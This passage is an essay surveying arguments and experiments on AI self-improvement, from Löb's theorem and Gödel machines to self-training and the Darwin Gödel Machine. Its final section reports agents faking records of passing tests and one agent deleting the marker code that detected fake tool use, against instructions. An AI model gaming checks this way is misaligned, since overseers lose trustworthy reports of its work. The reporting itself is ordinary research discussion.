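That follows only if the machine depends on the rest of civilisation as much as a person does. Yudkowsky points out that this was not true in chess or Go, where a single program surpassed everything that human players had worked out together. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. He thinks their brains combined badly because speech is such a slow way to connect them. The example is weaker than it looks, because a crowd that has to agree on one move at a time cannot divide up the work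 as scientists do.

Chiang illustrates the point about dependence with a program as capable as an average programmer. Running it for a year at 100 times human speed would be like locking someone in a room for a century with one assignment, and he doubts much would come of it. But if societies are what improve, software can form them too. A million copies that read and criticise one another's work would be much more like a civilisation than like one person in a locked room. Evans and colleagues observe that AI agents can already split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results.

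The physicist David Deutsch sees no reason to treat AI as a special case, because the world already has billions of people. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that speed, copying and shared goals would be enough to make AI different. But people may benefit from communicating slowly. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can exchange so little information, and that machines without this limit may never need such models.

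In another interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet also objects that science progresses at a constant rate even though it uses exponentially more people and money. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries, and their total importance did not rise from one period to the next. As researchers use up the easy discoveries in a field, they need longer training and more expensive equipment to make new ones. Chollet expects self-improving AI to face the same growing difficulty, but he calls this an intuition and not a proof.

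Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world GDP refutes the general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. It does, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about science, since an economy can grow exponentially while each discovery takes more work than the last. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, though he blames human bureaucracies and doubts that a single machine would have the same problem. Barak thinks science has been accelerating, because physicists build better computers and then use them to do physics. The disagreement is hard to settle because the importance of a discovery, like intelligence, has no natural unit.

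Chollet even says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would spend so much time waiting for results. Even then, a century of AI research would take two years.

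## Does a mind have to understand itself to improve itself?

Better tools for changing the brain would not help people much if nobody knew what to change. Some writers suspect that people will never know, because a mind can't fully understand itself. If that is true of every mind, the same limit might also stop an AI system from improving itself, even one that can easily edit its own code.

The best-known version of this idea is a joke that if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. Ted Chiang repeats it in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) and credits it to Emerson Pugh, a research engineer at IBM. He probably credits the wrong Emerson Pugh. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the joke to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who wrote that his father, Emerson M. Pugh, had used it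 around 1938. The father was a physicist, according to Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*. The IBM engineer was Emerson W. Pugh, who would have been about nine then, going by the birth date in Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it*.

Engineers understand computer chips with billions of transistors, though none could say where every transistor is. They know the patterns that repeat across the chip and leave the rest to colleagues and software. This gives reason to doubt the joke's assumption that a mind can understand only things simpler than itself. The rules that build a brain may also be much shorter than a full description of one. A person's DNA would fit in about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's trillions of connections. People might therefore learn how brains work without learning every detail of any brain, though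 a short set of rules can still be very hard to understand.

Chiang supports the joke with the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have sequenced its genome, traced the origin of each of its 959 body cells and mapped every connection between its 302 neurons, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour. Chiang expects people to need most of their 86 billion neurons to understand the worm's 302, which would leave little hope of understanding the human brain.

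The worm is a good reason not to assume that a wiring diagram explains a mind. It is weaker evidence that biologists aren't intelligent enough to understand one, because they also lack measurements. The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often didn't travel as the diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release molecules that act at a distance. Biologists have also changed the worm without fully understanding it. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that a mutation in a single gene more than doubled its lifespan. A longer life is not a better mind, but the example shows that a large improvement to a complicated system may require very little knowledge of how the whole system works.

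### Problems that may be closed to us

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether the famous limits in logic apply to self-knowledge. He thought they suggested that nothing able to represent itself can do so completely, much as people can't see their own faces without a mirror. But he offered the link to logic as an analogy, and he also considered that people might not be intelligent enough to understand their own minds. A giraffe's brain probably works on much the same principles as ours, but a giraffe isn't intelligent enough to work them out. People may be just below the level required, or just above it, and a more intelligent being might find the principles clear.

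The difference matters for Good's argument because a logical barrier would apply to every machine in the chain, while a shortage of intelligence would last only until someone built a machine clever enough to understand brains.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people cannot solve the problem of how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property, as a monkey can never grasp what an electron is. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it. People can observe their experiences by looking inward and their brain cells by examining the brain, but neither method shows them both.

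Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand McGinn's question. That weakens the comparison, although people may understand a question without being able to answer it. McGinn's problem is about consciousness, but Chalmers's argument depends only on intelligent behaviour. A designer who never understood why brains are conscious could still build a machine that designed better machines. McGinn's idea would count against an intelligence explosion only if people were also unable to grasp some concept that AI design requires, and he gives no reason to think so.

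### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have tested self-knowledge more directly. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people to choose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, none mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

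Introspection is a system's access to its own states and processes from the inside. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements. They thought people explain their behaviour with common-sense theories of why anyone would behave that way. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

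Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this conclusion was too sweeping, and that psychologists should ask when people have access to their mental processes. They also pointed out that no single shopper could have detected the effect of position, which the researchers could detect only by comparing many shoppers. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, but that asking them afterwards why they acted as they did invites guesswork. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may even have been right. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to the latest pair unless it seemed worse, the last pair would often win, but they would not be responding to its position.

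The critics make a good case that people know more about their own thinking than Nisbett and Wilson allowed. But the experiment still shows that a person can be confident and wrong about what affected a choice, so anyone who tried to improve their own mind by introspection alone would make mistakes. They could also study themselves from the outside, as the researchers studied their subjects, by keeping records and running experiments.

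### A program that has its own source code

A program can do much better than a person at describing itself. It may seem that a complete self-description has to contain a description of itself, and so on forever, but von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoided this by using one description twice, and a sentence can do the same:

Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

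An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it ends up with an exact copy of it. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result in 1938. As Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, state it, for any computable procedure f that turns the code of one program into the code of another, there is a program e such that

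φₑ = φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes. Suppose f takes any code and produces a program that counts the characters in that code. By the theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so e counts the characters in its own code. The same works for any other computable task. A programmer can therefore write "get my own source code" as a line in a program, knowing that some program does this.

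*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the theorem to construct a program that runs its own code inside a simulated computer, where it can try out changes. So logic doesn't prevent a system from having a complete description of itself.

A complete description of a system doesn't show how to improve it. Chiang's example in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* is a compiler, which translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run. An improved compiler can make itself faster by translating its own source code, but translating it again only produces another copy. Like Yampolskiy's program for speeding up code, the compiler soon stops improving, even though it has its complete source code throughout.

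### What no general method can decide

A program can't work out everything about what its own code will do, even if it can read that code. Turing's halting problem, mentioned above, is one example. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a much broader result about any property that concerns what programs compute and that some programs have and others don't. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Being a better AI researcher than its predecessor looks like a property of this kind.

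Moser and colleagues apply this to self-improvement. They imagine a gate, a program that looks at a current system p and a proposed successor q and always answers "accept" or "reject". They want the gate to accept every real improvement and nothing else, and they show that this is impossible even when "better" has a very simple meaning. Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1, and 0 otherwise, and that p prints 0. By Kleene's theorem, someone can write a successor q that gets its own code, runs the gate on it and does the opposite of what the answer calls for:

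- If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. It also doesn't help to ask only for a search program that finds one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, because someone could write a list whose only promising entry does the opposite of what the search result implies.

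These limits apply to methods that must work for every possible successor, including ones written to defeat them. They don't prevent a system from finding a particular improvement. For example, a program that sorts a list by comparing every pair of entries needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million entries. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most about 20 million. A short proof shows that merge sort always gives the right answer, and another bounds the number of comparisons. A program could find both proofs and switch to merge sort without contradicting Rice's theorem.

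A gate can avoid bad changes by rejecting any it can't prove to be good, but it will then miss some good ones. It can also use a limited test instead. Moser and colleagues show that if the gate runs each of a finite number of proposals for a fixed time, it can reliably find one that scores higher on that test. But the test may not measure what matters. They construct a series of updates in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true score.

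*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about generality. An agent can get better at tasks it has seen, but it has no general way to certify from the inside that it, or a successor, will do well across all the tasks it hasn't seen. The agent may still have improved without that certification.

### Predicting oneself

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future, even in a world without quantum chance. To do so, it would need a complete description of its present state, but recording the description would change that state. He later extended the argument to knowledge, reasoning that if people could predict their future discoveries, they would already have made them.

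The physicist David Wolpert published a more general proof in 2008, covering any device that answers questions about the universe it is part of. No such device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" "Yes" is wrong because the device did not answer "no", and "no" is wrong because it did. A faster device, or one more powerful than any ordinary computer, would fail in the same way.

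Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a thinker inside the world has to fit its model of the world inside that same world, and has to reason about itself as one more physical thing. Its model must therefore leave things out.

A mind can design a better one without predicting everything it will do. You can be fairly sure that a much stronger chess player will beat you, even though you can't predict their every move. If you could, you could play as well as they do. Similarly, anyone who could predict everything a more intelligent successor would do would already be as capable as the successor. Researchers use the term "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor in more general terms. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how a system can do this reliably when its future versions may be far more intelligent than it is.

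### The Gödel machine

Self-reference is a more serious problem for a system that changes itself only when it can prove the change is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the fullest design for such a system, the Gödel machine.

The machine has a goal, which Schmidhuber writes as a utility function u, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms describing the hardware, the cost of each operation, the goal, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial software. It then works as follows:

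1. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what the machine reads in its own memory, so no incorrect line can get into a proof.
2. These small programs can also write a candidate for replacing some or all of the machine's software.
3. The machine checks whether a proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time t would be better than carrying on.
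4. If it does, and there is still enough time before t, the machine switches to the candidate. The candidate can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A target theorem has the form

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(carry on with the present software)

Carrying on would include searching for other candidates, so the theorem also implies that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that it is better than waiting for an alternative, by the machine's own measure. The new software may still not be the best possible. The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment the change takes.

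Reading its own memory gives the machine limited introspection. It labels each reading with the time because the contents keep changing. Some parts, such as the counter that records which instruction it is executing, change when the machine reads them. It can sometimes deduce such values from its code, but it may never be able to determine others. Schmidhuber accepts this because the machine needs to prove only that a particular change is worth making.

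The proof search would be very slow. It runs in phases, and a program of n bits gets 2^(i − n) steps in phase i. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps to find a useful proof would get them in phase 30, by which point the search may have used about two billion steps. Each extra bit in the program doubles the length of the search. The machine could speed up its search by rewriting the searcher, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite would be useful.

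Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. He is less worried by Rice's theorem, because it concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. That is a fair reply, but the proofs still depend on the axioms about the environment. Few changes will be provably good if these axioms specify little about how the world will respond, and the machine may prove things that are false if they assume more than the designers know.

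Also, a change that provably serves the machine's goal may not make the machine more intelligent. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that is rewarded for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. It may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the machine can't prove this itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a stronger result, which implies that the machine can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

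Suppose a formal system T can prove the statement "if T proves S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, T can then prove S itself. So if T cannot prove S, it also cannot prove that its proofs of S would be reliable.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which says "if T proves L, then S is true". It goes like this:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it has proved L, since it can check the proof. Putting these together, T proves S. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
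2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Combining this with step 1, it proves "if T proves L, then S is true".
3. That is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
4. T can check that it has proved L, so by step 2 it proves S.

If S is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem gives Gödel's result, because a system that could prove that it will never prove 0 = 1 would also be able to prove 0 = 1.

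Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, for proof searches that stop at a fixed length. The theorem can even be helpful. A program might cooperate with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of this program will both find such a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

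### Successors that reason with the same strength

Löb's theorem becomes a problem for self-improvement when a system has to trust the proofs of its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which forms a repeating pattern.

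Suppose a machine A has to keep a greenhouse above freezing, and takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, meaning that the greenhouse will stay above freezing. A considers building B, which has the same axioms and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. A can easily prove that B will take only actions B has proved safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, A must also prove that any action provably safe from its axioms is safe. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that action safe. A would therefore have to check every action B might take in advance, which would make B's extra speed of little use.

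A could approve of B if B had weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T and can't approve another in this way. Each successor could prove less than its maker, though it might still be faster. Myhill's machines can build successors that prove more than they do only because they don't check them in this way.

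The Gödel machine partly avoids the difficulty because it compares a change with making no change. If doubling the searcher's speed frees time for activities that earn rewards, the machine can prove the benefit without assuming that its later proofs are sound. But if the saved time goes into finding more rewrites, the benefit depends on those rewrites being good, and the machine could conclude that they will be good only by assuming that its proofs are sound.

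### Ways round the obstacle

A system that simply trusts itself can put off an important task forever, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) discuss in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. If the agent trusts the proofs of its later versions, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Without such trust, the agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself, according to the summary from MIRI, the institute where both researchers worked.

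Another possibility is to restrict what the successor may do. The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine then couldn't fix any flaws or slowness in the protected parts.

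Weaver also proposes replacing truth with the weaker "assertibility", which roughly means having good enough grounds to assert something. A system can then endorse all its own theorems as assertible, and approve of a successor on that basis. But it can't in general go from "this is assertible" to "this is true", so its endorsement is weaker than a claim that the theorems are true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes a similar approach to logics of knowledge and belief. It shows that several standard ones become inconsistent when the agents they describe can reflect on themselves, and offers two modified logics that avoid this problem.

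The most natural way around Löb's theorem is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Schmidhuber likewise thought that the most realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements are true with some probability, because all physical hardware makes errors.

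Avoiding Löb's theorem does not alone show that such agents will trust their successors, so Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent does not prefer to modify itself. In their simplest result, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. They assume that its reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. A plan that includes self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can work out everything it will ever do in one calculation.

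An agent that decides one situation at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it will choose red whenever q is above two thirds. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself. To prove that an agent of this kind won't want to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps never arise, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

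These results are about keeping an agent as it is, which matters if the agent has properties that people want to preserve. They are of little help in understanding how an agent could improve. Faster thinking is one of the most useful improvements for a real machine, but it has no value to an agent that is rewarded only for its behaviour and already finds the best plan without effort.

Relying on probability also lets errors build up. If each generation is 99 percent sure that the next one is sound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 49 generations in the earlier example are sound is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61 percent. If each is 99.99 percent sure, the chance rises to about 99.5 percent. A long chain therefore needs either very reliable checks or a way to notice mistakes and undo them.

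### Whether improvement needs introspection

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-improvement may require a different kind of self-knowledge. They propose that a system may have to cross a threshold before it can achieve complete, sustained self-improvement without outside help, like von Neumann's threshold for machines that build more complex machines. To cross it, the system would need to obtain and use an adequate description of whatever part of itself it is improving, and to simulate how that part works. They don't think current language models have crossed it, and note that in most attempts to have these models improve themselves unaided, the gains soon level off.

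This is a reasonable account of what a system would need if it had to do everything for itself, but it is less convincing as a condition on improvement in general. The paper allows that the description can be compressed, and it presents the threshold as a hypothesis, which Kleene's theorem alone does not establish. It also gives other reasons why self-improvement levels off, including poor feedback and the harm done by training models on their own output. A designer working on a copy can also study it from outside, as an engineer does, without introspection.

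Limits on self-understanding therefore seem to be the weakest objection to Good's argument. People may never know every detail of their own brains, and a machine may never be able to predict all its own behaviour, but finding an improvement requires only enough knowledge to tell that one version is better than another. The theorems of Rice and Löb restrict certainty, so they limit improvement only for a system that won't change without proof or must never miss a good change. A system that accepts some risk can improve further, but it will sometimes replace itself with something worse, and it may not notice.

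## Improvement without self-understanding

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang anticipates the reply that people could make a system more intelligent without fully understanding it. He says this implies that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone only has to find, and he isn't sure there are many good candidates. No single weight in a neural network controls intelligence by itself, but the usual training method calculates whether to raise or lower each of the network's billions of weights.

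### Gradient descent on one number

Engineers call this method gradient descent, and it works the same way on a single number as on billions. Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a number w, which starts at 1. A passenger travels 2 km and pays $6, but the program predicted $2. Squaring the difference gives a measure of the error:

error = (2w − 6)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

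The program now needs to know whether to raise or lower w. It could find out by trying a slightly different value. Raising w from 1 to 1.01 lowers the error from 16 to about 15.84, so the error falls at a rate of about 16 for each unit of w. Calculus gives the exact slope, 4(2w − 6), which is −16 here. The program then moves w in the direction that lowers the error:

new w = old w − step size × slope

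With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. Repeating the calculation soon brings w close to 3, which is the right answer for this trip.

| Round | w | Predicted fare | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | $2.00 | 16.000 | −16.00 |
| 2 | 2.600 | $5.20 | 0.640 | −3.20 |
| 3 | 2.920 | $5.84 | 0.026 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 2.984 | $5.97 | 0.001 | −0.13 |

A step size of 0.3 would make the first step overshoot to 5.8 and nearly double the error. Engineers usually find a good step size by trying several.

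A large network follows the same rule. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network's arithmetic and finds the slope for every weight in one pass. This requires no information about what any weight is for, and the network doesn't need a description of itself.

But the program does need the $6. If it used its own prediction of $2 as the correct fare, the error would be (2 − 2)² = 0, the slope would also be 0, and w would stay at 1. So when a system is supposed to improve itself, we have to ask what supplies the correct answer, as the real fare does here.

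### A compiler and a Go player

The compiler in Chiang's example can speed itself up only once because all the ideas were already in the source code that the programmer wrote. When the compiler translated its own code, it only finished putting those ideas into effect.

Chiang considers compilers a useful precedent because they are programs that generate programs. However, an ordinary compiler doesn't try out different source code and measure the results. In 2023 DeepMind described a program, AlphaDev, that did try out different code and measure the results. It built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and earned a reward when a routine sorted its test lists correctly and quickly. Some of its routines for very short lists were up to 70 percent faster than the ones in a standard C++ library, which then adopted them. AlphaDev improved sorting code, not itself, but measuring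 correctness and speed let it go beyond what its programmers had written.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero did improve itself. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually picked a better move than the network alone would have. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Gradient descent then adjusted the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result, which made later searches better.

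After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so its network alone would almost never have beaten the full program. It got this strong using only the rules and a great deal of computation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that people designed the learning procedure, and that it stayed fixed while the program's play improved.

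Even when every game is scored correctly, self-play tests a program only in the situations that arise in its games. KataGo, a later Go program that also learned mainly by self-play, became stronger than any person. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to beat it, and by 2023 that opponent was winning more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The opponent let KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's stones, and KataGo failed to respond in time. An amateur player learned the tactic and won with it. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness, because it rarely met an opponent that exploited it.

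### Models that check their own answers

A language model answering an open question has no rulebook to judge the result. It may still be able to judge its own answers, if checking is easier than solving, as it is with a sudoku. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps. They define the generation-verification gap, which is the amount by which a system judges answers better than it produces them, as

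gap = (average score of the answers it keeps) − (average score of all its answers)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right. It then checks them and accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so about 52 percent of the kept answers are right, a gap of 12 points over the original 40 percent. Training the model on the kept answers should raise its accuracy by roughly that much. If it had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero no matter how many it rejected.

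Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each problem 128 times and judge every answer. With almost every judging method, the smallest models had no positive gap on school mathematics, although they got some problems right. With some methods, the gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, once the researchers allowed for how much room each model had left to improve.

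On trivia questions the gap almost disappeared. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering its answers added less than 0.3 points. This makes sense because a model that hasn't learned a fact usually can't check an answer about it.

The same model solved 9 percent of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and filtering raised this to about 26 percent. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Checking a sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but those models couldn't do it reliably.

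The researchers then repeated the cycle of answering, checking and training on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. They had expected the improvement to stop eventually, because no new information came in. The models' answers also became less varied. A trained model was more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to find the right answer at least once in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have thrown out correct answers that were too unusual for them to recognise.

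These models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may check their work better and keep improving for longer. But in this experiment a bigger model didn't improve for more rounds than a smaller one, so ability alone may not remove the limit.

### Training on one's own problems

In later experiments, models wrote their own exercises. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, a model makes up small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It might have to work out what a program prints, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the model's answers. Without any exercises written by people, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics. The average gain was larger for a model with 14 billion weights and smaller for one with 3 billion.

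R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, also appeared in 2025 but had no such outside check. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions that another copy can solve about half the time. The second copy answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics in three rounds. But as the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third.

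If training continues long enough, a model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers can learn to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that this method first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but accuracy later collapsed while agreement among the model's answers stayed high.

A third system, SEAL, came from Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, also in 2025. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and the researchers reward notes that lead to better answers. The model's score rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent, slightly more than when it trained on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. After two rounds, further rounds added little. When the model studied one passage after another, it also got worse at questions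 on the earlier ones. People had written the questions and answers that determined the reward.

A model can improve even without a reliable answer key. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when they gave rewards at random, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that training made the model more likely to use a method it already knew, in this case reasoning in the form of computer code. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Short-term gains in self-training, including some of those above, may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

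### When models learn from their own output

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse, because rare things can disappear by chance and nothing brings them back. Suppose one word in a hundred in the original text is "heron". If a model learns how common each word is and then writes 100 words at random with those frequencies, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent chance that "heron" doesn't appear. A second model that learns only from those 100 words will then never use it, and neither will any later model in the line.

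Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The models declined much less when a tenth of each generation's training text came from the original articles.

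In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation replaces the previous data with its own. After n generations, the error is n times as large as in the first. If each generation adds its data to everything that came before, the newest data makes up a smaller share each time, and the error is at most

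1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Developers usually do keep their old data, so the *Nature* experiment is a poor forecast of what will happen to them. But keeping the old data only stops the error from growing. To make a model better than the first one, something has to separate good output from bad, and Song and colleagues describe a reliable verifier as one of the most effective ways to prevent collapse as well.

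### The Darwin Gödel Machine

All these methods change a model's weights. It is also possible to leave the weights alone and improve the ordinary software around the model. A coding agent combines a language model with a program, often called a scaffold, which gives the model instructions and lets it run commands and edit files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had agents of this kind rewrite their own scaffolds. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a change only with a proof that it is beneficial. The Darwin version uses test scores instead:

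1. The process starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent goes through the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
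5. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in Python projects. The original agent had solved 20.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new features were ones a good engineer might add. For example, the original agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, while later agents could replace just that line. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

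The researchers compared this with two simpler versions. When the original agent made all the changes to later agents, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents had become better at making changes. When the system kept only the newest agent, one bad change could hold back everything after it. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. Keeping weaker agents in the archive therefore helped with a problem Chalmers had considered, that a series of small improvements can end on a local peak.

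The underlying model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed throughout, as did the tests and the rule for choosing parents. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of the tasks and the original agent 19.0 percent. The improvements therefore also helped a model other than the one that had produced them. But a better scaffold can only make better use of a model, and the researchers acknowledge that the model limits the whole system. They left training a new model to future work because it requires so much computation.

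The agents also found ways to score well without doing the work. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that agents sometimes faked a record of running software tests and passing them. The fake record then became part of the agent's input, so the agent continued as though its changes had passed.

The researchers tried to have the system fix this. They added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, and checked whether the model was reproducing those markers in text it had made up. They scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided fake tool use. One agent got 1.67 by making real improvements. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, because it had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check reported no fakes because there were no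 markers to find. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and said this kind of behavior happened more often when they didn't hide it.

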